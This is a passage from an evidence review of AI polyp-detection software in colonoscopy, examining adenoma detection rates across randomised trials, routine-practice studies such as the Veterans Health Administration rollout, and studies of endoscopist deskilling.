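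Trials that included endoscopists of differing experience had conflicting results on who benefits more. In the Eagle-Eye trial in Hong Kong and mainland China, published by Xu and colleagues in 2023, experts gained about 4 points more than the rest, while in the Taiwanese trial the less experienced gained more. *Usefulness of AI-Equipped Endoscopy for Detecting Colorectal Adenoma during Colonoscopy Screening*, a Japanese case series of 100 patients, also found a larger gain among the less experienced. Non-experts went from 1.11 to 1.66 adenomas per procedure and experts from 1.45 to 1.70, but the series had no randomised control group.

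*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports on a Danish trial in which investigators allocated 795 patients at four centres by a method that was only partly random. ADR was 59.1% with GI Genius and 46.6% without it, a gain of 12.5 points. The gain was significant among experts (59.9% compared with 47.3%, or 12.6 points) but not among non-experts. This difference in significance can easily mislead, because non-experts must also have gained roughly 12 points if experts handled a similar share of patients in both arms. The non-experts' result probably missed significance because they examined too few patients.

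Most of these comparisons also involve too few endoscopists to be conclusive. Suppose five experts and five trainees each examine 80 patients, half of them with the software. With an ADR of around 40%, the gains measured in the two groups would differ by more than 14 points one time in twenty, even if the software helped both groups equally. The 4-point gap in Xu's much larger trial could also be due to chance. If half of its 3,059 patients were in each experience group, the gap would have had to be about 7 points or more to be statistically significant.

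More patients reduce that kind of error, but they can't make up for having too few endoscopists. People respond to the boxes differently, and one trainee who ignores them changes the average of five. If the true gain varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average gains of two groups of five would still differ by more than 10 points one time in twenty, even with unlimited patients. Such a trial would measure the effect on those ten people very well but provide little evidence about experts and trainees in general.

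NICE's reviewers also found that trials defined experience in different ways, few reported results for each experience group, and those that did often hadn't balanced the groups when randomising. The clinical experts who advised NICE said that years of practice are not a reliable measure of skill. The reviewers cite a meta-analysis that found no strong evidence that skill changes the effect of computer-aided detection.

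On present evidence, the software seems to help endoscopists at every level of experience, perhaps somewhat more where baseline detection is low. A better test would record each endoscopist's ADR before the trial, adjust it for the kind of patients they see, and include dozens of endoscopists across the range. Soleymanjahi and colleagues suggest that future trials randomise endoscopists instead of patients, which would require investigators to recruit that many.

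## Results in routine practice across hospitals

Early studies of computer-aided detection (CADe) in routine practice mostly found little or no gain in the adenoma detection rate (ADR), and at one large Israeli hospital the rate fell after it introduced the software. Most of these studies couldn't explain the disappointing results because they had too few patients or no fair comparison group. The US Veterans Health Administration has since compared 42 facilities that had the software with 97 that didn't. The change in ADR was about 5 percentage points better at the facilities with the software. This difference is smaller than the average gain in randomised trials, but it matches the gain in trials where detection was already high.

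### Why the gain might shrink outside a trial

Endoscopists in routine practice can leave the software off, whereas a trial protocol requires them to use it. At the MD Anderson cancer centre in Houston, they left it off in half of their cases. MDedge reports that the software didn't improve detection there among endoscopists whose detection rates were already high.

If the software adds 8 percentage points to ADR when it is on, and endoscopists use it for half of their patients, the hospital's ADR rises by only 4 points. A study large enough to detect the 8-point gain seen in a trial could easily miss a 4-point gain. Restricting the comparison to colonoscopies in which the software was on may bias the result, because endoscopists may switch it on for patients they expect to have polyps, or on days when they have time to search carefully.

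Routine practice also includes colonoscopies with poor bowel cleansing or hurried withdrawal, which some trials, such as the CADDIE trial, excluded from their analysis. The software has little chance to help in these examinations.

If part of the gain in the open trials came from extra effort, that part would disappear in routine use even if everyone left the software on.

### Before-and-after comparisons

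The easiest way for a hospital to evaluate the software is to compare the hospital's ADR before and after installation. *Artificial Intelligence-Aided Colonoscopy Does Not Increase Adenoma Detection Rate* (Levy, Bruckmayer and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which had installed GI Genius in all its endoscopy rooms. ADR was 35.2% in the six months before installation and 30.3% in the six months after.

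The study in *Artificial intelligence-aided colonoscopy does not increase cancer detection* (Gotkine, 2022) measured adenomas and polyps, not cancers, despite the title. Thirty gastroenterologists did 2,175 colonoscopies before AI assistance was introduced and 1,969 afterward. Adenomas per colonoscopy (APC) fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Procedure time fell from 24 to 22 minutes overall, and from 22 to 21 minutes when endoscopists found no polyps.

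Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, because the numbers of patients imply a true fall of between 2 and 8 points. The shorter procedures suggest that endoscopists may have searched less thoroughly, perhaps because they trusted the software. But other things may have changed at Sheba between the two periods, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the software's.

Standards and habits change over time, which can distort before-and-after comparisons. The American standards of 2024 raised the minimum ADR and increased the recommended minimum withdrawal time from 6 to 8 minutes. An American hospital that compared 2022 with late 2024 might well see an improvement even without computer-aided detection. The same problem affects a much larger records study, described in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower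 Interval CRC* (2026), that compared colonoscopies from 2015–2019 with others from 2022–2025.

The mix of patients can change too. Karthikeyan, Delfino and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared 434 colonoscopies that one experienced American surgeon did before GI Genius arrived with 380 done afterwards. ADR fell from 35% to 31%, which could be due to chance. The share of patients being followed up for earlier polyps rose from 23% to 35%. These patients tend to have more adenomas, so the change should have raised ADR. The surgeon also withdrew the colonoscope about a minute faster on average. The software may have had no effect, or it may have partly offset a decline that had another cause. One surgeon's results are weak evidence that it doesn't help experts.

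Regression to the mean can produce an apparent improvement. Suppose 100 endoscopists all have a true ADR of 40% and each does 100 colonoscopies. By chance, about 18 of them will record a rate of 35% or less, and those 18 will average about 33%. If their hospital gives them the software because of their low scores, their average will return to about 40% when each does another 100 colonoscopies. They will seem to have gained 7 points even if the software has no effect.

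People may also work more carefully when they know someone is measuring their results. If the measuring starts when the software arrives, the extra care will look like an effect of the software.

Investigators can remove many of these distortions by following a control group that goes through the same period without the software. They then subtract the control group's change:

**Difference in differences = (ADR after − ADR before, with the software) − (ADR after − ADR before, without it)**

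The result is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the software. Assigning hospitals to the groups at random makes that more likely if each group has enough hospitals.

### Stanford: a null result with a wide margin of error

The best known of the early studies with disappointing results is *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023). It tested GI Genius at Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit for three months in 2022, with the university's five other units as controls. The investigators deliberately did very little to promote it. Staff had the manufacturer's standard training and taped small reminders to the monitors. Each endoscopist decided whether to switch the software on, without being told what the investigators expected to find.

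Endoscopists used the software in 97.2% of eligible colonoscopies, so lack of use can't explain the result. The main analysis covered 619 screening and follow-up colonoscopies by 24 endoscopists and, for each endoscopist, an equal number done just before the test.

| Stanford units | ADR before | ADR during the test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GI Genius | 41.8% | 40.1% | −1.7 |
| Without | 40.7% | 35.8% | −4.9 |
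| Difference in differences | | | +3.2 |

ADR fell slightly at the unit with the software but fell further at the others, so the estimated effect of the software is a gain of 3.2 points, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). At an ADR of 40%, that interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 11. The paper's title claims more than the data support, since they are compatible with a gain as large as the average in the trials.

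A difference in differences contains the random error of four rates, so it needs a lot of patients. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain would take roughly 3,000 colonoscopies in each of the four groups, and Stanford's groups had between 538 and 619. ADR in the control units fell by 4.9 points without the software, the same fall as at Sheba in Israel, so the software may not explain the Israeli result. With so few patients, much of the fall in the control units may have been chance.

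Endoscopists with the lowest previous detection rates didn't improve either. Their ADR was 28.5% before the test and 27.5% during it, so a ceiling on performance can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

Withdrawal times don't support Ladabaum and colleagues' main concern, that endoscopists might have exposed the bowel wall less carefully because they felt reassured by the software. When endoscopists removed no polyps, average withdrawal time rose from 13.4 to 16.3 minutes with the software, while it fell slightly at the control units. The relative increase of 26% just missed statistical significance. Endoscopists may have spent the extra minutes checking false alerts, which would lengthen a withdrawal without exposing more bowel.

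### What the Stanford endoscopists thought

Distrust of the software doesn't seem to explain the result. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed the same endoscopists, 22 of whom replied. After using the software, 90% were enthusiastic about artificial intelligence in endoscopy and 81% trusted GI Genius to detect polyps on the screen. They recalled being enthusiastic beforehand too, but the survey asked about both periods only after the trial ended, so their memories may be unreliable.

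About four in ten of the same people found the false boxes bothersome, a similar share disliked the sound, and 12 of them turned it off. Only two thought the software had found a clinically meaningful number of polyps they had missed.

Watkins and colleagues then told the endoscopists the results and surveyed them again. Of the 21 who replied, 62% were surprised, and 62% agreed that the software may not have found many additional polyps. Those who were best at detection were significantly more likely than the others to suspect that endoscopists had become less careful when exposing the bowel wall. In interviews, some said the test had been too short for them to learn to use the software well, and others wanted a better introduction to it. One suggested that doctors at a university hospital with fewer patients might be less tired than those in busy community clinics, but no single explanation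 won general support.

### Eight studies pooled

In 2024, Patel and colleagues pooled eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients. The adenoma detection rate was 44% with the software and 38% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (risk ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.28). The Hospitalist's *Jury is still out on CADe* reports the analysis as showing that the software "fails to improve" the detection rate in the real world. Adenomas per colonoscopy were 0.93 with the software and 0.79 without it. Neither the number of harmless growths found per colonoscopy nor the withdrawal time differed significantly.

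A risk ratio of 1.11 is a relative gain of 11%, about half the 21% average in the pooled randomised trials. But the interval includes both no effect and the trials' average, so these studies don't show that the software fails in practice.

Patel and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the results. A third of their studies favoured ordinary colonoscopy, while none of the randomised trials in an earlier meta-analysis had. This made them doubt whether the software helps at all. The contrast has since weakened, because ADR was slightly lower with the software in the American community trial AI-SEE, for example. Differences between patients can also reverse the direction of a result in non-randomised studies. In a commentary in The Hospitalist, the gastroenterologist Nabil Mansour notes that the pooled results varied with study design, including whether the control patients came from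 the same period or an earlier one.

Another pooled analysis of routine practice found an ADR of 36.3% with the software and 35.8% without it. Ham, Lee and colleagues cite this as a small but statistically significant improvement in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (2025). A difference of half a percentage point would matter very little to a hospital, and the biases in non-randomised studies could easily produce it.

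### Three recent studies from single hospitals

Claassen, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, cite an estimate that doctors other than gastroenterologists do 51.6% of colonoscopies in rural America. They studied two general surgeons and a family doctor at a small hospital in Pullman, Washington, which received GI Genius through a grant programme that the system's manufacturer helped to fund. The group's ADR rose from 30.1% to 35.8%, just above the new American minimum.

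One of the surgeons, whose ADR rose from 31.2% to 40.1%, accounted for more than half of the extra patients with a detected adenoma. The other surgeon's rate rose by only 2 percentage points. The text reports 1,128 colonoscopies before the software, but the three doctors' figures add up to 1,228, and only the larger number fits the reported ADR.

Claassen and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may simply have improved with practice, as the study ran from April 2021 to October 2024. They also had no withdrawal times from before the software was introduced. Withdrawal with the software took over 10 minutes on average, and if the doctors had previously been faster, the extra search time could explain some of the gain. The new American standards also came out during the study.

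Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, compared colonoscopies done with GI Genius at an Austrian hospital in 2020 with others from random months in 2017 and 2018. They grouped the endoscopists by experience:

| Endoscopists | Previous colonoscopies | ADR without | ADR with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | Under 500 | 21.5% | 42.9% |
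| Intermediate | 500 to 1,000 | 36.8% | 41.3% |
| Experts | Over 2,000 | 33.3% | 39.8% |

The trainees' result does not establish that the software brings trainees up to expert level, because it comes from only about 50 patients and the two periods included different kinds of patients. Planned removal of a polyp was the reason for 15.2% of colonoscopies in 2020 and 6.5% of the earlier ones. Someone who comes to have a known polyp removed is very likely to count towards ADR, with or without the software. The earlier reports also gave no clear reason for more than a third of examinations.

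Endoscopists found advanced adenomas in 16.8% of patients in 2020, compared with 7.9% of the earlier patients. The Spanish trial of more than 3,000 people found practically no gain in advanced lesions with the same product, so the patients in 2020 almost certainly had more disease. That would have raised the ordinary ADR as well.

Ham and colleagues compared patients examined during the same period at a Korean hospital with four endoscopy rooms, two of which had a system called SmartEndo. A nurse assigned patients to rooms as part of the normal routine. The investigators then matched 474 patients from the rooms with SmartEndo to 474 from the other rooms on characteristics such as age, sex, reason for the colonoscopy and inspection time. ADR was 35.9% with the software and 26.4% without it, and APC was 0.69 compared with 0.43. Detection of advanced adenomas and sessile serrated lesions didn't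 differ significantly.

The matching did not account for which endoscopist did the colonoscopy. Two experienced endoscopists with ADRs of about 20% did 47% of the eligible ordinary colonoscopies but 40% of the assisted ones. Among all eligible patients, before matching, the gap in ADR between assisted and ordinary colonoscopies was nearly 8 percentage points. If trainees, low detectors and high detectors had done the same shares of the ordinary colonoscopies as of the assisted ones, the gap would have been about 5.5 points, which is borderline significant. The endoscopists also knew that the hospital was monitoring their performance. The affiliations listed on the paper include SmartEndo's manufacturer.

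The two low detectors gained almost nothing, with an ADR of 20.0% with the software and 19.3% without it. They may have rushed, which would limit how much the software could help, but this is a guess because Ham and colleagues don't report inspection times for each endoscopist. Across patients, those whose inspection lasted at least six minutes had more than five times the odds of a detected adenoma.

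The single-hospital results are spread very widely:

| Study | Comparison | Colonoscopies without, with | ADR without | ADR with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues, Israel | Before and after | 2,175, 1,969 | 35.2% | 30.3% |
| Karthikeyan and colleagues, United States | Before and after, one surgeon | 434, 380 | 35% | 31% |
| Claassen and colleagues, United States | Before and after, three doctors | 1,228, 1,644 | 30.1% | 35.8% |
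| Bernhofer and colleagues, Austria | 2017–2018 and 2020 | 356, 335 | 32.3% | 41.0% |
| Ham and colleagues, South Korea | Same year, matched patients | 474, 474 | 26.4% | 35.9% |

The first four studies all tested GI Genius, but their results ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of nearly 9. Differences in patients, periods and endoscopists probably account for much of that range, so an average of the studies would be a poor measure of the software's effect.

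### The Veterans Health Administration study

The VA had the advantage of being a single national organisation with well over 100 endoscopy units and shared records. In 2022 it could not afford GI Genius software for every centre, according to MedPath's copy of the study's registration, *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*. It therefore ran an experiment, choosing at random which facilities would get the software first.

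*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compares 42 facilities chosen to receive the software with 97 control facilities that did not receive it. The chosen facilities received the software between October 2022 and February 2023. The investigators gave each control facility a random "deployment date" so that they could divide its colonoscopies into before and after in the same way. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*, the investigators excluded centres that had obtained such software by other routes.

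The study covered 334,200 colonoscopies by 816 endoscopists. It included nearly ten times as many patients as the 44 trials combined in the largest pooled analysis of 2024.

| Facilities | Colonoscopies before, after | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with GI Genius | 71,594, 35,399 | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 (3.5 to 4.7) |
| 97 without | 151,792, 75,415 | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.3) |
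| Difference in differences | | | | +4.9 |

Without the software, ADR at the 42 facilities would presumably have fallen by 0.7 points, as it did elsewhere, to 50.0%. It was actually 54.9%, so about one more patient in 20 had an adenoma detected than expected. The confidence intervals in the table are probably too narrow because they don't seem to account for the grouping of patients by endoscopist.

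The main analysis used a regression model to adjust for other differences and found an odds ratio of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). The unadjusted rates in the table also give 1.22, so the adjustment made little difference, as expected when facilities are randomly assigned to get the software. The odds of detecting an adenoma rose by 22%, while the number of patients with a detected adenoma rose by about 10%. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes the 22% as an increase in likelihood rather than odds.

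That is half the 21% relative gain in the pooled trials, but very close to the average gain of 4.8 points, or 9%, in trials where the control group's ADR was at least 45%. So at hospitals that already detect many adenomas, the benefit doesn't seem to have shrunk much outside trials.

The selection may not have been entirely random. According to a summary of a conference talk by Dominitz (2025), the first wave of devices was targeted at facilities with low ADRs. If low scores influenced the choice, regression to the mean would have raised ADR at those facilities even without the devices. The possible error is small, because the two groups started only 1.1 points apart. Comparing only the two groups' ADRs afterwards still gives a gain of 3.8 points.

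### Which endoscopists improved

The previous trials had too few endoscopists to show whether the software mainly helps those with low ADRs. The VA study included 269 endoscopists at facilities with the software and measured each one's ADR beforehand. Dominitz and colleagues divided them into five groups by that earlier rate and found no significant difference in benefit between the groups. In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, Dominitz says he had expected endoscopists with low ADRs to benefit more, but that even those with initial ADRs above 65% improved.

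Medical specialty, sex and years of experience made no significant difference either. The benefit was slightly larger in older patients. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the odds ratio rose by 2% for every five years of age, or about 8% over 20 years.

Among endoscopists whose ADR had been below 40%, 55% reached 40% or more after their facilities introduced the software. At the control facilities, 20% of such endoscopists did so without the software, through regression to the mean and other changes. The difference of 35 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the software's effect than the full 55%, which a before-and-after study would have attributed to it.

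Those 35 points are consistent with the finding that everyone gained about equally. Only low detectors start below the 40% threshold, and a gain of 5 points is enough to move anyone just below it over the line.

### Other lesions, harmless tissue and time

The software wasn't associated with better detection of sessile serrated lesions after adjustment, although the pooled trials of GI Genius had suggested a gain of about a quarter. Cancer detection didn't differ significantly between the groups.

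Endoscopists at the two kinds of facility took samples of harmless tissue at similar rates. This shows that they rarely acted on false alerts, although GI & Hepatology News treats it as a sign that the software didn't increase such alerts. Withdrawal time didn't change significantly, but that result comes from about 13,000 colonoscopies, or 4% of the total.

The investigators had no record of whether the software was on during any particular colonoscopy, so the study measures the effect of having it available, whether or not endoscopists turned it on. If they used it for 80% of patients, the gain when it was on would be about 6 percentage points instead of 4.9. The study also lacked data on the reason for each colonoscopy, on polyp size and on advanced adenomas, so the extra adenomas may have been mostly tiny, as they were in the trials. VA patients are mostly men, who have more adenomas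 than women, so other hospitals may see a smaller gain in percentage points. The VA's own research programme paid for the study.

### The survey of users

The VA also surveyed 124 endoscopists who had used the software. Nearly 78% liked it, and about three quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. Half thought it produced too many false alerts, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. The respondents were fewer than half of the endoscopists at the 42 facilities, and those who liked the software may have been more willing to reply.

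Calafiore reports that 40% of respondents noticed no effect on their own ADR, 46% noticed a slight improvement and 2.4% a marked one. Without keeping count, an endoscopist would struggle to notice that they were finding adenomas in one more patient out of every 20. At Stanford, 38% of endoscopists believed that the software had improved their detection rates, although their unit's ADR had fallen slightly. Hospitals therefore need to measure detection rates to know whether the software works.

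### Why the VA found a gain when others didn't

The VA study's larger size is enough to explain why it detected a moderate gain and the Stanford study did not. The confidence interval for Stanford's odds ratio, 0.83 to 1.56, includes the VA's estimate of 1.22, so the two results are consistent.

The size of the Israeli study can't explain its result, because a fall of 2 to 8 points is incompatible with a gain of 5, but its lack of a control group might. The VA's before-and-after change of 4.2 points was close to the controlled estimate only because detection elsewhere in the organisation was stable. At Stanford, detection elsewhere was not stable, and accounting for the controls turned an apparent loss into a gain. Nobody knows how detection at Sheba would have changed without the software. It is also possible that the software made endoscopists there less careful.

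Newer software is a less convincing explanation. Mansour points out that frequent updates can make older studies out of date, but the VA installed its devices less than a year after Stanford did, and the American surgeon whose ADR didn't improve started using the same product in July 2022, just before the VA.

The setting may have helped, since older men have many adenomas to find, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. In a randomised trial at one VA centre, Wei, Chen and colleagues found a lower ADR with assistance (*Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy among Veterans*, 2023). The wide range of results in the trials of GI Genius also suggests that the average across 42 facilities includes some where the software did not improve detection.

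### Equipping every facility

Based on the results and the survey, the VA decided to buy the software for all its facilities. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the VA has about 155 endoscopy units, which do around 240,000 colonoscopies a year. If the 4.9-point gain holds across the VA, endoscopists will detect adenomas in nearly 12,000 more patients a year. An editorial that Calafiore describes was more cautious, questioning whether the software is worth its cost everywhere or only in selected places, and raising the concern that trainees may come to depend on it.

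The gain may shrink over time. The summary of Dominitz's 2025 talk mentions a slight decline in ADR over a second six months, possibly because endoscopists were using the software less. ADR could also have declined if endoscopists had searched harder while the detection boxes were new to them. The VA should be able to tell these explanations apart in future, because the reporting software in its endoscopy units now tracks when endoscopists use CADe, according to a summary of Dominitz's slides.

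## How endoscopists perform without the system after using it

Few studies have measured how well endoscopists detect adenomas without computer-aided detection (CADe) after they have become used to it. At four Polish centres, the unassisted adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months of CADe's introduction. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such fall, and a small study of trainees found better unassisted detection among those who had learned with CADe. A change in the mix of patients could explain much of the Polish result, but the studies that found no fall could have missed a moderate one.

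### Learning, reliance or no change

Regular use of the software could improve unassisted detection. The boxes often mark small, flat polyps near the edge of the picture, and an endoscopist who sees enough of these polyps marked may learn to notice them without help. If so, unassisted ADR should rise and stay higher after the endoscopist stops using the software.

Regular use could also lead to deskilling, in which endoscopists perform worse without the software because they are used to its help. Endoscopists who expect a prompt may search less actively, as the reduced eye movement in the laboratory suggests. A quarter of the American veterans' hospital endoscopists surveyed worried about relying on the software too much. If endoscopists only become less attentive, their performance should fall on days when the software is off and recover soon after they stop using it. Losing the ability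 to recognise polyps would probably take longer, and so would regaining it.

Performance without the system may also stay the same, especially among endoscopists who formed their habits over thousands of colonoscopies. The effect may differ between groups, since a trainee could learn from the same boxes that make an expert less attentive.

### The fall at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied centres that introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID in November and December 2021 for a trial called ACCEPT. The equipment automatically switched the software on on some days and off on others. The investigators compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre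 after the introduction, to give endoscopists time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

| Unassisted colonoscopies | Before introduction | After introduction | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
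| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The adenoma detection rate was 25.3% (186 of 734) on days when the software was on.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. They describe their study as the first in any field of medicine to suggest that exposure to artificial intelligence might harm an outcome that matters to patients. A press article, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), reports that deskilling seems to be starting in medicine and other fields.

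### Fewer adenomas found, or fewer to find

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, which left the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before the software was introduced and 1,382 from after, including those done with the software on. Patients from the waiting lists may have had less pressing reasons for a colonoscopy, and fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible source of bias.

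The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered ADR, but the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised it, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. ADR also fell in every group when they sorted patients by the reason for the colonoscopy, although none of those falls was statistically significant.

However, the adjustment was coarse. The model divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. It separated patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, from everyone else, so it grouped patients being followed up for earlier polyps with those who had no recorded reason for the colonoscopy. Patients with no recorded reason made up 35% of the total before the system was introduced and 40% after.

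Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy: Could It Be Making Us Worse?*, also suspects differences between patients remain after adjustment. She notes that the study has no withdrawal times, so it cannot show whether endoscopists were simply faster in the second period. She is also unsure whether the trial's randomisation covered all the unassisted patients in that period. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how artificial intelligence affects clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and general trends over time to the possible explanations.

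The ADR in assisted colonoscopies was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, which is a further reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which ENDO-AID raised ADR by about 20% in relative terms. That gain would raise the later unassisted rate of 22.4% to about 27%, close to the observed 25.3%. The results are therefore roughly what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas and the software worked as usual, or if endoscopists searched less carefully both with and without it.

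The number of adenomas found per patient can help distinguish a poorer search from a change in patients. In the hypothetical group of 100 patients used earlier, an endoscopist who misses 30% of adenomas would have to miss about 52% for ADR to fall by a fifth, as it did in Poland. That would be a surprisingly large decline in performance for such experienced endoscopists in a few months. Among patients with at least one adenoma found, the average number found would also fall by about 12%. In Poland, this average hardly changed, from 1.91 before to 1.92 after, which fits a change in patients better. But the confidence interval for the difference, −0.36 to 0.34, includes a 12% fall.

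The unchanged number of advanced adenomas is similarly hard to interpret, because the two periods together included only about 90 of them, and the true rate could have fallen or risen by nearly half. The result could mean that endoscopists still found the lesions that matter most, and it is slight evidence against the later patients having had less disease.

### Which centres and endoscopists changed

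The fall was concentrated in the two centres that had started with the highest rates. The later figures in this table follow from the published totals:

| Centre | Unassisted ADR before | Unassisted ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
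| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with low rates had less room to get worse, but accept that regression to the mean could explain the pattern. Without Centre 3, the overall change is −4.5 points (interval −9.5 to 0.6).

The results follow a similar pattern when split by the endoscopist's sex. The five women's ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. There is no obvious reason why the software would affect women five times as much as men, whereas regression to the mean would bring both groups towards the same rate.

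The early figures also include oddly similar numbers of colonoscopies from four centres, between 197 and 201 each, although the paper reports including all eligible ones from about three months. A target of 200 per centre would explain this, but the paper doesn't mention one. If there was a target, how staff chose the 200 could have affected the ADR.

The results for individual endoscopists are weak evidence. Only four had a higher ADR after the system was introduced, but the average endoscopist did just 42 unassisted colonoscopies before that and 34 after, so chance alone could move one person's measured change by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Budzyń and colleagues advise caution with these figures. They defend the main result by arguing that such experienced endoscopists' skills were unlikely to change for other reasons over a short study period. That argument is reasonable,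 but it doesn't rule out a change in patients.

### The letters and the reply

Three letters followed in the same journal. In one, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, in which a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion, from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less when a tool does it reliably and attend more to others. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without the software, and schedule regular practice with it off.

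The recommendation is sensible, but the Polish data give no sign that endoscopists used the freed attention to expose more of the lining. If they had, assisted ADR should have risen above its old level, but it did not.

Levartovsky and Kopylov work at Sheba Medical Center, the Israeli hospital whose ADR fell after it installed GI Genius. They fear that endoscopists end up "looking for AI markings and not for polyps", and that trainees may never learn to search systematically. They are especially concerned about sessile serrated lesions, which Budzyń and colleagues did not count in ADR. They want trainees to have regular sessions without the software.

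In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any loss could be greater for sessile serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also agree with a third letter, from Kyle Lam, that the effect on less experienced endoscopists needs proper trials. They say their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. Their reference to reduced performance after "AI withdrawal" is misleading because the endoscopists were still using the software on other days.

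### Three years at a Japanese hospital

A hospital in Yokohama had the software in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its endoscopists also worked both with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed them from January 2021 to December 2023. They excluded 13,245 of 18,962 patients, then matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists did these colonoscopies.

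*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract on the same data, reports an adenoma detection rate of 40.5% with the EndoBRAIN-EYE software and 32.4% without it. The investigators mainly wanted to know whether unassisted detection changed over time, so they tracked it with a cumulative sum, a running score that compares performance with a target.

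In a simple version with a target ADR of 25%, each colonoscopy with a detected adenoma lowers the score by 0.75 and each one without raises it by 0.25. An endoscopist whose ADR is 25% ends up at zero on average. One with an ADR of 35% lowers the score by about 5 over 50 colonoscopies.

Okumura and colleagues grouped endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate before the software was introduced. For those at 25% or above, the score for unassisted colonoscopies fell below the limit for acceptable performance, meaning they did better than required. For those under 25%, the score stayed between the acceptable and unacceptable limits. The investigators conclude that unassisted detection didn't decline and that learning accelerated in the higher-detecting group.

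The claim about learning is doubtful because a cumulative sum is better at showing that performance is adequate than that it has improved. In the example, the score of an endoscopist with a constant ADR of 35% would fall steadily without any learning. If their ADR dropped from 40% to 30%, the score would keep falling, but more slowly. Unless the target was each endoscopist's own earlier rate, the analysis could miss some deskilling among endoscopists with high ADRs.

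The matched data also include only about 44 unassisted colonoscopies per endoscopist over three years, fewer than the 50 in each block the investigators used to test the score. The data can therefore show the trend for a group but not for most individuals. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the result reassuring but warns that the study comes from one hospital and that its authors include developers of the software. The editorial also says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, which can't be right because that study included none.

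### An argument about cancers in the Japanese data

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point to a different result from Yokohama. Endoscopists found more large adenomas, more high-grade adenomas and more cancers without the software. Henry and East suggest that the software's boxes draw endoscopists' attention to trivial lesions and away from serious ones.

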